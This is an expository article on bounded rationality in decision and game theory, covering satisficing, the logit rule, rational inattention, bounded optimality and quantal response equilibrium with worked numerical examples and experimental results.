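# Decision-making among agents of limited rationality

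## What a fully rational player does, and what can be limited

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits on attention, memory, computation or foresight that affect the choice. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study it, and most define it by contrast with an idealised agent who has no such limits. Two bodies of theory describe this agent. Decision theory covers one agent choosing alone, possibly under uncertainty. Game theory covers several agents, called players, whose results depend on one another's choices.

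### One agent choosing alone

The idealised agent has a set of possible actions, beliefs about what each might lead to, and preferences over the outcomes. Each outcome x has a number u(x), its utility (in games, its payoff), which represents those preferences. An action's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability p: V = Σ p·u(x). The agent takes the action with the highest V. A fair coin toss that loses €10 or wins €20 is worth ½u(−10) + ½u(20). Whether that is better than staying out depends on u, which need not be proportional to money.

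John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when such numbers exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out, an agent's preferences fit the formula if they meet three conditions:

- Ordering: the agent can rank any two prospects, and the rankings never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if P is at least as good as Q and Q at least as good as R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.
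- Independence: a preference for P over Q survives mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third prospect.

None of this explains how the agent arrives at the ranking. Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) lists what economists take for granted about the agent: it knows every option, has a complete ranking of them, calculates without limit or error, and chooses the same way however the options are described. The last assumption failed badly in an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that Rubinstein reports. Two groups of subjects heard about a disease that would kill 600 people, then chose between the same two options, described differently to each group. In one group, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. In the other, 78 percent preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400.

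### Several players

In a game each player picks a strategy, a complete plan of what to do in every situation that could arise. When the game consists of a single simultaneous move, a strategy is just an action. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

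The four payoffs have standard names. T = 5 is the temptation to defect, R = 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, P = 1 is the punishment for mutual defection, and S = 0 is the sucker's payoff.

If a player believes that the other will cooperate with probability q, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q, and defecting has 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting yields 1 + q more for every q. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given a player's beliefs about what the others will do, so defection is the best response to every belief. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, even though each player gets 1 from it and would get 3 from mutual cooperation.

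Some games have no equilibrium in definite actions. In one such game, two people each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match while the second wins if they differ. No pair of definite actions is stable because the loser would always do better by switching. In equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. This is a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to actions. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat the probabilities as the other players' uncertainty about a player's definite choice, so nobody needs to randomize.

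### The two assumptions inside an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger use a small game that can be read as Rowena and Colin choosing where to meet. If both go to A, they get 2 each. If both go to B, they get 1 each, and if they miss each other, they get nothing. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. Suppose Rowena goes to B because she expects Colin there, while Colin goes to A because he expects Rowena there. Each has chosen the best response to what they believe, but the result is not an equilibrium because their beliefs are wrong.

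Nash equilibrium assumes that players choose best responses and that their beliefs are mutually consistent, meaning that each player's beliefs about the others match what the others do. Aumann and Brandenburger show that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. No player has to know that the others are rational. In one of their examples, Rowena is certain that Colin will go to B and goes there too, even though she thinks it as likely as not that he is choosing B by mistake. Their choices still form an equilibrium. More is required when the equilibrium is in the players' beliefs about actions rather than in the actions themselves. Two players must then know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's beliefs. Three or more players also need a common prior, which means that their probabilities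 differ only because their information differs, and their beliefs must be common knowledge.

Rubinstein distinguishes two readings of equilibrium, which differ in how players come to know one another's choices. In the first, a player takes the others' behaviour as given, as a driver does with local driving habits. In the second, a player works out what the others will do from their payoffs and information alone, which is far more demanding.

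One family of models drops best response but keeps correct beliefs. Rubinstein illustrates it with a rule from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which a player picks each action with probability proportional to its expected payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if two such players each expect the other to cooperate with probability p, each cooperates with probability 3p/(1 + 7p). This equals p when p = 0 and when p = 2/7, so there is a steady state in which both keep cooperating about 29 percent of the time and both know it. The 29 percent figure is not robust, because adding the same constant to every payoff moves it towards one half as the constant grows, even though this would not change the choices of a maximiser of expected utility. Rubinstein uses the rule only to show that equilibrium analysis does not require maximisation.

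Another family of models assumes that players respond sensibly to their beliefs but drops the assumption that those beliefs are correct. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes an election with a left, a centre and a right candidate, in which each voter forms beliefs by asking two acquaintances how they intend to vote. If both name the same candidate, the voter treats the race as settled and votes for their own favourite. If they name different candidates, the voter picks the better of those two. Suppose 40 percent of voters favour the left, 40 percent the right and 20 percent the centre. The vote shares settle when about 24 percent of each wing's supporters vote for the centre, which then wins with roughly 39 percent.

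### Reasoning backwards, and knowing what others know

Suppose two players meet in the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly three times, both know this, and each wants the highest total. In round 3 there is no later round to influence, so each player defects, as in the one-shot game, whatever happened earlier. In round 2 both players foresee these defections and cannot change them, so only the payoffs of round 2 count, and each defects again. The same argument applies to round 1. Each player ends with a total of 3, but would have had 9 if both had cooperated throughout. This method of solving the last decision first, treating its answer as fixed, and working back one step at a time is called backward induction. With a hundred rounds, the same reasoning leads both players to defect in every round.

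With each step back, though, a player has to know more. To defect in round 3, a player only has to be rational. To defect in round 2 for the reason given, the player must also know that the other will be rational in round 3. In round 1, the player must know that the other knows this too. A game of a hundred rounds requires ninety-nine layers of knowledge. Theorists usually grant all of these layers by assuming common knowledge of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows that, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

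The argument runs into difficulty if one player cooperates in round 1, which a rational player supposedly never does. The other must then decide whether this was a slip or a sign that the opponent is not rational, and in the second case the forecast for rounds 2 and 3 may no longer hold. Specialists disagree about what follows. Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, list papers with apparently contradictory conclusions. Robert Aumann derived backward induction from common knowledge of rationality, while Kaushik Basu, Cristina Bicchieri and Giacomo Bonanno found the assumption problematic or even inconsistent in games with successive moves. Much depends on whether "rational" also covers what a player would do in situations that rational players never reach.

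Logical omniscience is the further assumption that an agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. In chess, for example, backward induction can in principle solve the game by labelling every final position as a win, a loss or a draw, then working back to the opening. Ernst Zermelo's theorem from the early twentieth century implies that the starting position has a definite value, so an idealised player who knows the rules also knows that value.

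The usual model of knowledge has a set of possible states of the world, and an agent knows a fact if it holds in every state the agent cannot rule out. A theorem holds in all states, so the agent knows every theorem, and Rubinstein points out that the theorem's length or difficulty makes no difference. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noted the problem in 1967 that somebody betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

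### Simon's proposal and Rubinstein's demand

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this "global rationality" with a kind that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms have. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, the classical calculations when a choice is at all complex. He argued that some constraints on a choice lie within the chooser, and that a theory of rational choice should count them along with the external ones. In chess, for example, looking sixteen moves ahead from the middle of a game, eight by each side, means considering about 10²⁴ legal lines of play. By searching for a good move instead of the best one, Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions. He acknowledged that most of his evidence came from this exercise and common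 experience. Simon began using the phrase "bounded rationality" in 1957.

Economists' standard defence of assuming rationality was that people may choose *as if* they maximised, whatever goes on in their heads. Rubinstein examines when this holds. An observer can describe someone as a maximiser so long as the option they choose from a large set is also the one they choose from any smaller set that still contains it. A few simple rules pass this test, but many plausible ones fail. Suppose a shopper looks only at the first and last items in a catalogue and buys the better one. The shopper likes b best, then a, then c. If the catalogue lists a, b and c in that order, the shopper buys a. If c is removed, the shopper buys b, even though a is still available.

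Rubinstein concludes that a model of bounded rationality must state the procedure by which the agent decides. He calls a model in which agents merely violate some requirement of rationality, with no reasoning behind the violation, "a bad model". Simon was not satisfied with this either, and in a 1996 letter, which Rubinstein printed at the end of the book, he complained of armchair theory and asked for evidence about which models were worth building. Rubinstein replied that economic models exist to clarify how concepts relate to each other and need not predict anything. Simon's position is stronger for anyone who wants to know what people will do, but modeling a procedure that nobody follows can still show that a familiar result depends on an unnoticed assumption.

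Designers of artificial agents have to choose a standard of rationality too. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) describes four from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Perfect rationality means maximising expected utility with every action. Calculative rationality means that the agent would find the best action eventually, perhaps too late to use it. Bounded rationality, in Simon's sense, means settling for an action that is good enough. Bounded optimality means doing at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources.

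The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Rubinstein's book, put his finger on a difficulty with the whole enterprise: an ideal optimiser has one course of action open, while there are many ways to fall short of the ideal. The main ones are these:

| What is limited | The fully rational player | The limited player |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | takes in every option and relevant fact | looks at some and misses others |
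| Accuracy | always takes the best action | favours better actions but slips |
| Depth of reasoning | follows "I think that you think" without end | stops after a few steps |
| Model of others | predicts the others correctly | has a simplified or false picture of them |
| Memory | can use the whole history of play | can use only part of it |
| Computation | calculates instantly and for free | pays in time or effort, or never finishes |
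| Logical knowledge | knows every consequence of what it knows | is unsure of facts it could in principle work out |

The rows overlap. One player may have a poor model of others because a good model takes too much computation, and another may stop reasoning after two steps to save effort.

### Why other players make a difference

When an agent chooses alone, only its own limits matter, but in a game, a player with no limits may have to act differently because another player has them. For example, in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who can only cooperate first and then copy the player's previous move, defecting in every round earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while cooperating twice and then defecting earns 3 + 3 + 5 = 11.

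Rubinstein gives a commercial example, from work with Michele Piccione. A seller posts a price each day, which two customers learn only after a trip that costs them 3. The service is worth 6 to the first customer and 4 to the second. With a constant price the seller can do no better than charge 3 and serve the first customer alone, for a profit of 3 a day. But suppose the customers forecast prices from past patterns, the first using the last three prices and the second the last four. The seller can then repeat a sixteen-day cycle of 5s and 1s in which every run of four prices occurs exactly once:

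5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 5, 5, 1, 5, 1

After any three prices, a 5 and a 1 are equally likely to come next. The first customer therefore always expects to pay 3 on average, finds the trip just worthwhile, and buys every day. The second can predict each price and comes only when it is 1. The seller now earns an average of 3 a day from the first customer and ½ from the second, 3.5 in all. If both customers had the same memory, no such pattern would help the seller.

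Limited rationality can also make possible something that full rationality would rule out. In a model by Jacob Glazer and Rubinstein, the director of a business school wants to admit only applicants whose preferences among three options are consistent, meaning not circular, and has to publish the admission rules in advance. Fully rational applicants would read the rules and give whatever answers passed. The applicants in the model start from their true answers and, if these break a rule, change only the answer that rule points to. The director can therefore find four rules that admit every applicant with consistent preferences and reject all the others, although some of the consistent applicants have to lie to get in. Glazer and Rubinstein also found signs in experiments that many people do make up lies by starting from the truth.

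The seller and the director both benefit from knowing how the people they face reason, but this is hard to learn. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi survey the methods artificial agents use to model their opponents, and find that these often work only under restrictive assumptions, including some prior knowledge of the opponent.

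## Choosing when attention and thinking are costly

Even an agent choosing alone may do well to settle for less than the best option, because inspecting options and thinking about them take time and effort. Models of such an agent differ in whether they penalize inspecting each option, departing from a habit, or becoming less uncertain.

### Stopping at good enough

Simon's best-known procedure is satisficing, which means looking at options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. In his 1955 article, he called the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory an aspiration level.

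In simple cases, an agent can calculate the best aspiration level instead of relying on habit or a guess. Suppose a shopper wants a used bicycle. Any bicycle is worth between €0 and €100 to the shopper, with all values equally likely, and inspecting one takes time worth €2. If the best bicycle so far is worth t, the next one is better with probability (100 − t)/100, and the improvement then averages (100 − t)/2. The expected gain from one more inspection is therefore (100 − t)²/200. This equals €2 when t = 80, so the shopper should keep looking until a bicycle is worth at least €80.

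With that threshold and plenty of bicycles, the shopper inspects five on average, spends €10 on inspections and buys a bicycle worth €90 on average, for a net gain of €80. A threshold of €90 would take ten inspections on average and a threshold of €60 would take two and a half, and either would reduce the average net gain to €75. If each inspection cost €8, the best threshold would fall to €60.

A purchase alone does not show whether the shopper was satisficing, since any bicycle might have been the first satisfactory one. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, derives two predictions for when the order of search is visible. A satisficer should choose the last option they looked at, unless they have looked at everything, and the value of the best option so far should predict whether they keep searching. Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing*,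 found in an experiment that most subjects searched in sequence and stopped at a satisfactory value. The value at which they stopped also changed systematically with the decision environment, which is evidence against a fixed habit but does not show that subjects found the optimal threshold.

### The logit rule

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that accepts an option with a probability that depends on its payoff, whereas a satisficer with a fixed threshold accepts or rejects each option with certainty. The agent draws an option at random from a default policy, which gives the probability of choosing each option before any deliberation. It accepts an option with payoff u with probability exp(β(u − u*)), where u* is the highest possible payoff, and otherwise draws again. The precision β sets how strongly choice depends on payoff.

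Suppose two actions have payoffs of 1 and 0, the default policy proposes each equally often, and β = 2. The agent always accepts the better action when it is proposed and accepts the worse one with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.135, so it ends up choosing the better action with probability 1/(1 + 0.135) ≈ 0.88. Ortega and colleagues simulated the procedure with a million options. As β rose, the average payoff increased by less and less, while the number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to β. The size of the set makes no difference if the spread of payoffs stays the same, because the agent never needs to inspect every option.

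The same probabilities also solve a maximisation problem. Write q(a) for the default probability of action a, p(a) for its probability after deliberation and u(a) for its payoff. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)], measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its default. It is zero if p and q are the same. Suppose the agent chooses p to maximise its expected payoff minus a cost proportional to this divergence:

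F = Σ p(a)u(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)]

The solution takes three steps:

1. A little more probability on action a changes F at the rate u(a) − (1/β)(ln[p(a)/q(a)] + 1). At the maximum this rate is the same for every action. Otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate.
2. Call the common rate k. Solving for p(a) gives p(a) = q(a)·exp(βu(a)) × exp(−βk − 1), in which the last factor is the same for all actions.
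3. The probabilities must sum to 1, so that factor equals 1/Z, where Z = Σ q(a)·exp(βu(a)).

The result is the logit rule, p(a) = q(a)·exp(βu(a))/Z. Substituting it back into F gives (1/β) ln Z, the value of the decision after the cost of deliberation. For the two actions above, the results at different precisions are:

| β | Probability of the better action | Information cost in bits | Payoff net of cost |
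|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 2, always choosing the better action would raise the expected payoff by 0.12 but the cost by 0.18, so the agent does better to leave some room for error. (Natural logarithms give the cost in nats, and 0.33 nats is 0.47 bits.)

Adding a constant to every payoff multiplies the numerator and denominator of the logit formula by the same number, so the choice probabilities stay the same, unlike under Luce's proportional rule. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. In quantal response equilibrium, game theorists apply the logit rule to several players at once.

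*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the logarithm in the cost from three assumptions. The cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, rises as that probability falls, and adds up across stages. Only a logarithm has these properties. Going from eight equally likely options to one then costs three bits, whether the agent does it at once or by halving the set three times.

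This is a reasonable measure of effort for searching a large, unstructured set at random, but less so for calculation. Two sums may both have answers between 1 and 8, and so require three bits, even though one takes a second to work out and the other an hour. In *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, Gottwald and Braun (2018) use the divergence as a proxy for any resource, arguing that the use of every resource must rise with the amount of information processed. Even if that holds, the two need not rise in proportion. Other models directly penalize a program's running time or size.

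### Rational inattention

The agent in the derivation must expend effort to act on payoffs. In rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, the agent does not know the payoffs and must expend effort to learn about them. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what this implies for a choice from a finite list.

The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each state of the world, and the state determines the payoff of every option. Before choosing, the agent may obtain a signal of any precision about any aspect of the state. Its uncertainty is measured by entropy, −Σ P ln P, where P is the probability of each state. The signal costs 1/β times the expected fall in entropy. This is called the Shannon cost, after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Matějka and McKay justify it by imagining an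 agent who asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each, since the expected number of questions is proportional to the fall in entropy.

An agent who pays for information gains nothing from two different signals that lead to the same action, so the best signal amounts to a recommendation of what to choose. The probability of choosing a in a given state is then:

P(a | state) = P₀(a)·exp(βv(a)) / Σ P₀(b)·exp(βv(b))

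Here v(a) is the payoff of a in that state, P₀(a) is the probability of choosing a, averaged over all states, and the sum runs over all options b. This is the logit rule with P₀ as the default policy, which the agent also chooses as part of its strategy. An option that looks good beforehand gets a large weight, which raises its probability of being chosen even in states where its payoff is low. If the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary logit rule. Gottwald and Braun reach the same formula by letting an agent that faces many situations choose its default policy. The best default is the agent's own average behaviour, and the average KL divergence then equals the Shannon cost.

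The weights remove an objection to the logit rule that Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and the operator adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. Under the ordinary logit rule, the commuter now takes each a third of the time, so adding a duplicate bus reduces train use. A rationally inattentive commuter knows in advance that the buses have the same payoff and gains nothing by learning to tell them apart. The two buses therefore share the weight that the red bus had before, and the train keeps its half.

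If the buses can differ in speed, the commuter has a reason to study them. The lower the correlation between their speeds, the more likely it is that at least one bus is better than the train, and the less often the commuter takes the train. In an example from Matějka and McKay, each bus is fast half the time, when it is worth 1, and slow half the time, when it is worth 0, while the train is always worth ½. If exactly one bus is fast each day, the train is never best and the commuter never takes it. With β = 2.5, the formula implies that the commuter stops taking the train once the correlation falls to about −0.31, even though both buses are then slow on about 17 percent of days and the train would be best on those days.

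Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular. Take three options and two states:

| | State 1 (probability ¾) | State 2 (probability ¼) |
|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Option 2** | ½ | ½ |
| **Option 3** | 5 | −5 |

Suppose β = 2 and only the first two options are available. Learning the state would let the agent switch to option 1 in state 2, but the gain is too small to justify the effort, so it always takes option 2. Once option 3 is available, a mistake about the state can lower the payoff by several units, so the agent learns the state almost perfectly. It then takes option 3 in state 1 and, because it already knows the state, option 1 in state 2. Adding option 3 has raised the probability of option 1 from zero to about 25 percent. Matějka and McKay prove that this can happen in general, and that it cannot happen in any model where people add random noise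 to each payoff and choose the option with the highest total. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two explanations of erratic choice by adding options.

### Objections to the Shannon cost

The Shannon cost assigns the same cost to all yes-or-no questions, however hard they are to answer. Suppose a person earns a reward for saying correctly whether a jar holds more than 50 beans. The formula distinguishes states only by their payoffs, so the person is as likely to be right with 51 beans as with 99. The predicted probability of answering "more" jumps at 50 and is flat on either side. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026) point out in *Modeling information acquisition* that this probability rises gradually in an S-shape in laboratory tasks of this kind.

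They also note that people in perceptual experiments often respond less to incentives than the Shannon cost predicts. If someone earns a reward r for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states is true, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−βr)) of being right. A person who is right 88 percent of the time for a reward of 1 should be right 98 percent of the time for a reward of 2. Because accuracy at one reward determines the predicted accuracy at every other, the formula cannot fit people whose accuracy improves only slightly when the reward rises.

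Bloedel and colleagues propose a larger family of costs called *f*-information. A source of information produces a distribution of signals in each state. The cost measures how far these distributions lie from a common central one, and the function *f* defines the distance. One choice of *f* gives the Shannon cost, and others allow a much wider range of responses to rewards. Another member of the family, nested Shannon entropy, groups similar states. The agent first learns which group the true state is in and then which state it is, and the two steps can differ in difficulty. Under simple conditions, this nested cost produces the S-shaped curve.

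Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, objects that the Shannon cost covers only the final message, not the work behind it. Suppose there are two insurance plans, A and B. One covers teeth and the other covers eyes, and a customer will need one kind of cover but doesn't know which kind or which plan offers it. An adviser who says "take A" conveys one bit, the same as if the customer already knew their own needs. But when the customer doesn't know, someone has to find out both what the customer needs and what the plans cover.

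In Engh's model, the agent has to make separate efforts to identify the options and to learn which circumstances hold. Its choices then lean towards whatever is common in the environment as well as towards its usual behaviour. People sometimes choose an option that is worse than another in every circumstance, because ruling it out completely would take too much effort. Under Matějka and McKay's formula nobody chooses such an option, so data on dominated insurance plans, for example, could help decide between the models. Engh also concludes that shops and platforms should show a product more often if people choose it more often than they come across it.

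Most of the costs that economists have proposed, including Shannon's, are posterior-separable. Such a cost assigns a number to every belief the agent might end up with, and the cost of a signal is the average of these numbers. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (de Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) shows which preferences over menus, or sets of options, reveal a cost of this kind. The first condition is that if two menus are each worth no more than the set of options they share, combining them adds no value either. The second is that for every menu there is a single option that the agent values as much as the whole menu, and that adds no value when included in it. Preferences meet both conditions exactly when they reveal a posterior-separable cost that satisfies a mild smoothness requirement, so an experimenter who finds either condition violated can reject all such costs.

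Economists have not agreed on a replacement for Shannon's information cost. Information costs are hard to observe directly, and Bloedel and colleagues acknowledge that no alternative yet gives equally simple predictions. The logit formula is safest when the options look alike beforehand and all pairs of states are about equally hard to tell apart.

### Deciding how long to think

The shopper who stopped at €80 first had to solve an equation, which also takes effort. The rationally inattentive commuter has a harder problem, which is to choose the best of all conceivable ways to gather information about a bus. Both models account for one kind of effort but leave out the effort of working out how best to respond to it.

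Ortega and colleagues formalise the problem as an infinite regress. An agent that lacks the resources to maximise its utility U might instead maximise U − C, where C is the cost of deliberation. But an agent that maximises U − C perfectly is still perfectly rational, only with a different objective function. Maximising U − C has its own cost, C′, so the agent should maximise U − C − C′, which has a further cost, and so on. The higher-level problem is also typically harder than the original one.

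*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) assumes that the agent cannot reason about the cost of thinking, and treats this as the main difference from earlier work on reasoning about reasoning. The agent tries to maximise U until something interrupts it, at a moment it cannot foresee, and then acts on the best answer it has. To an outside observer, its choices look like a deliberate compromise between U and C. This explains how logit choices can arise without an infinite regress, but it doesn't help an agent that controls when it stops thinking.

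The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation, but the regress returns if the agent has to do this afresh for each decision. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore optimise the program that runs on the agent's machine instead of each decision. Given a machine M and a set of environments with known probabilities, a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher expected utility. The program does not have to prove that it is the best, or even represent its own costs, because the environment keeps changing while it computes, so time spent thinking automatically counts against it.

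In chess, for example, a program that searches every line to the end would find the right move but could take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of programs. At least one of them must have the best expected result under tournament rules, so the standard is always achievable.

Russell and Subramanian find the best program in some simple cases. Suppose an agent has three procedures for choosing an action:

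- A takes 2 seconds, and its answer is worth 0.2.
- B takes 5 seconds, and its answer is worth 0.5.
- C takes 7 seconds, and its answer is worth 0.7.

If the agent knows the deadline, it should run the best procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, C alone finishes in time with probability 0.3 and has an expected value of 0.21. Running A and then B gives an answer worth 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 if it falls later, for an expected value of 0.25. B alone does equally well, and no other sequence does better.

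They also simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters arriving at irregular intervals. It could use any of 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. At the best rate of arrival, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

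When the time limit is unknown, Russell and Subramanian build a program that runs solutions designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. In the three-procedure example, this program does at least as well as the best program designed for the actual distribution of deadlines, provided it runs on a machine four times as fast. They require optimality only up to a constant factor in speed because they expect strict optimality to be hard to achieve for all but very simple agents.

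Somebody still has to find the program, and the definition leaves out the effort this takes. For the mail sorter, an engineer can do the work once and use the program to sort millions of letters. Russell and Subramanian could not name the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer, and knowing that it exists does not help a player who is running a worse one. They show that learning can supply nearly optimal procedures, but their learning algorithm runs outside the agent. If the agent has to learn with its own limited memory, there may be no stable best program, and the agent may have to keep rewriting its own.

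The best program also depends on how likely each environment is. A program that is best on average may do badly in a rare situation, and a designer who misjudges the probabilities will choose the wrong program. If the environment includes other agents whose designers are making the same choice, the probabilities depend on which programs those designers pick, so the best program for one agent may change whenever another agent's program does.

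## Noisy best responses and quantal response equilibrium

When several players follow the logit rule in a game, one player's mistakes change the others' expected payoffs from their actions. The others may then adjust, which changes the first player's expected payoffs. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) for such players. In a QRE, all players respond noisily to payoffs and hold correct beliefs about one another's noisy play.

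### The definition and its limits

Take any guess at how likely each player is to choose each action. The guess determines the expected payoff of every action, and the logit rule turns these payoffs into choice probabilities. If the results match the guess, it is a QRE. In symbols, a QRE is a set of probabilities p such that, for every player i and action a,

pᵢ(a) = exp(βUᵢ(a)) / Σ exp(βUᵢ(b))

Here Uᵢ(a) is player i's expected payoff from action a when the others play according to p, and the sum runs over all of i's actions b. The payoffs on the right depend on p, so the equation usually has to be solved numerically.

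Every finite game has at least one QRE for each β. A small change in the guess about players' choice probabilities changes their expected payoffs only slightly, so the resulting choice probabilities vary continuously with the guess. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one guess matches the probabilities that result from it. Exact best responses are not continuous, because a tiny change in beliefs can switch a player completely from one action to another.

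When β = 0, players ignore payoffs and take every action equally often. Players take an action worth d less than the best one exp(−βd) times as often as the best one, and this factor shrinks to zero as β grows. QRE therefore approaches Nash equilibrium, in which players use only best responses to correct beliefs.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) derive the same model another way in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. Each player sees the expected payoff of every action plus a random disturbance and picks the action with the highest total. Normally distributed disturbances give one version of QRE, and extreme value disturbances give the logit version. A disturbance may be a miscalculation or a part of the player's tastes that an observer cannot see. In the second case, nobody makes a mistake, and QRE is an ordinary equilibrium of a game with private information.

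### An example in full

In this version of matching pennies, Row wins on one diagonal and Column on the other, but one of Row's prizes is much larger than the rest:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose Row plays Up with probability p and Column plays Left with probability q. Up is worth 9q to Row and Down is worth 1 − q, so Up is better by 10q − 1. Left is worth 1 − p to Column and Right is worth p, so Left is better by 1 − 2p.

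In a Nash equilibrium of this game both players randomize, and a player who maximises expected payoff randomizes only between actions of equal value. Row is indifferent when Column plays Left with probability q = 0.1, and Column is indifferent when Row plays Up with probability p = 0.5. Each player's equilibrium probability therefore depends only on the other player's payoffs. If Row's large prize rose from 9 to 99, Column would play Left 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, but Row would still play Up half the time.

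The logit QRE solves two equations:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(10q − 1)))

q = 1/(1 + exp(−β(1 − 2p)))

With β = 1, start from p = 0.5. Column is then indifferent, so q = 0.5, but this makes Up better by 4 and raises p to 0.98. Column now leans away from Left, q falls to 0.28, and p drops to 0.85. Repeating the two steps brings the numbers to p ≈ 0.89 and q ≈ 0.31, where they stay. Other precisions give these results:

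| β | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| infinite (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Row's own prize now matters. If the prize were 1 instead of 9, the game would be symmetric, and both players would choose each action half the time at every β. With a prize of 9, Row must play Up more than half the time at any positive, finite β. Otherwise, Column would play Left at least half the time, Up's expected payoff would exceed Down's by at least 4, and Row would play Up more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Because p is above 0.5, q is below 0.5. And since Row plays Up more often than Down, Up must have the higher expected payoff, which requires q above 0.1.

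This argument requires only that players choose the better of two actions more often than the worse one, so it does not depend on the exact form of the logit rule.

### Choosing among several Nash equilibria

When a game has several Nash equilibria, QRE provides a way to select one. At β = 0 there is a single QRE, with every action equally likely. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that, for all but exceptional combinations of payoffs, the path of QREs that starts there leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium as β rises to infinity.

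Rowena and Colin's game pays each of them 2 if they meet at A and 1 if they meet at B. If each goes to A with probability p, the expected payoff from going to A is higher than that from going to B by 3p − 1. This difference is positive at p = 0.5, so p rises above one half as β increases from 0. It reaches 0.80 at β = 1 and approaches 1 as β grows further. Once β exceeds about 3.1, two more QREs exist, one close to B and one that approaches the mixed equilibrium, but the path of QREs that starts at β = 0 doesn't connect to either.

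The path does not always lead to the equilibrium that is best for the players. Suppose B paid each of them 1.5 whether or not the other came. A player facing somebody who chooses at random would expect 1 from A and 1.5 from B, so the path leads to B, although each would get 2 if both chose A. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out where the path ends in almost all coordination games with two players and two actions.

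### Matching pennies in the laboratory

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested how a player's own payoff affects that player's choices. Their subjects played matching pennies once. The winner in each cell got 80 cents and the loser 40, except that Row got 320 at (Top, Left) in a second version of the game and 44 in a third. In Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time in all three versions.

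| Row's payoff at (Top, Left) | Top, observed | Left, Nash | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 8% | 91% | 80% |

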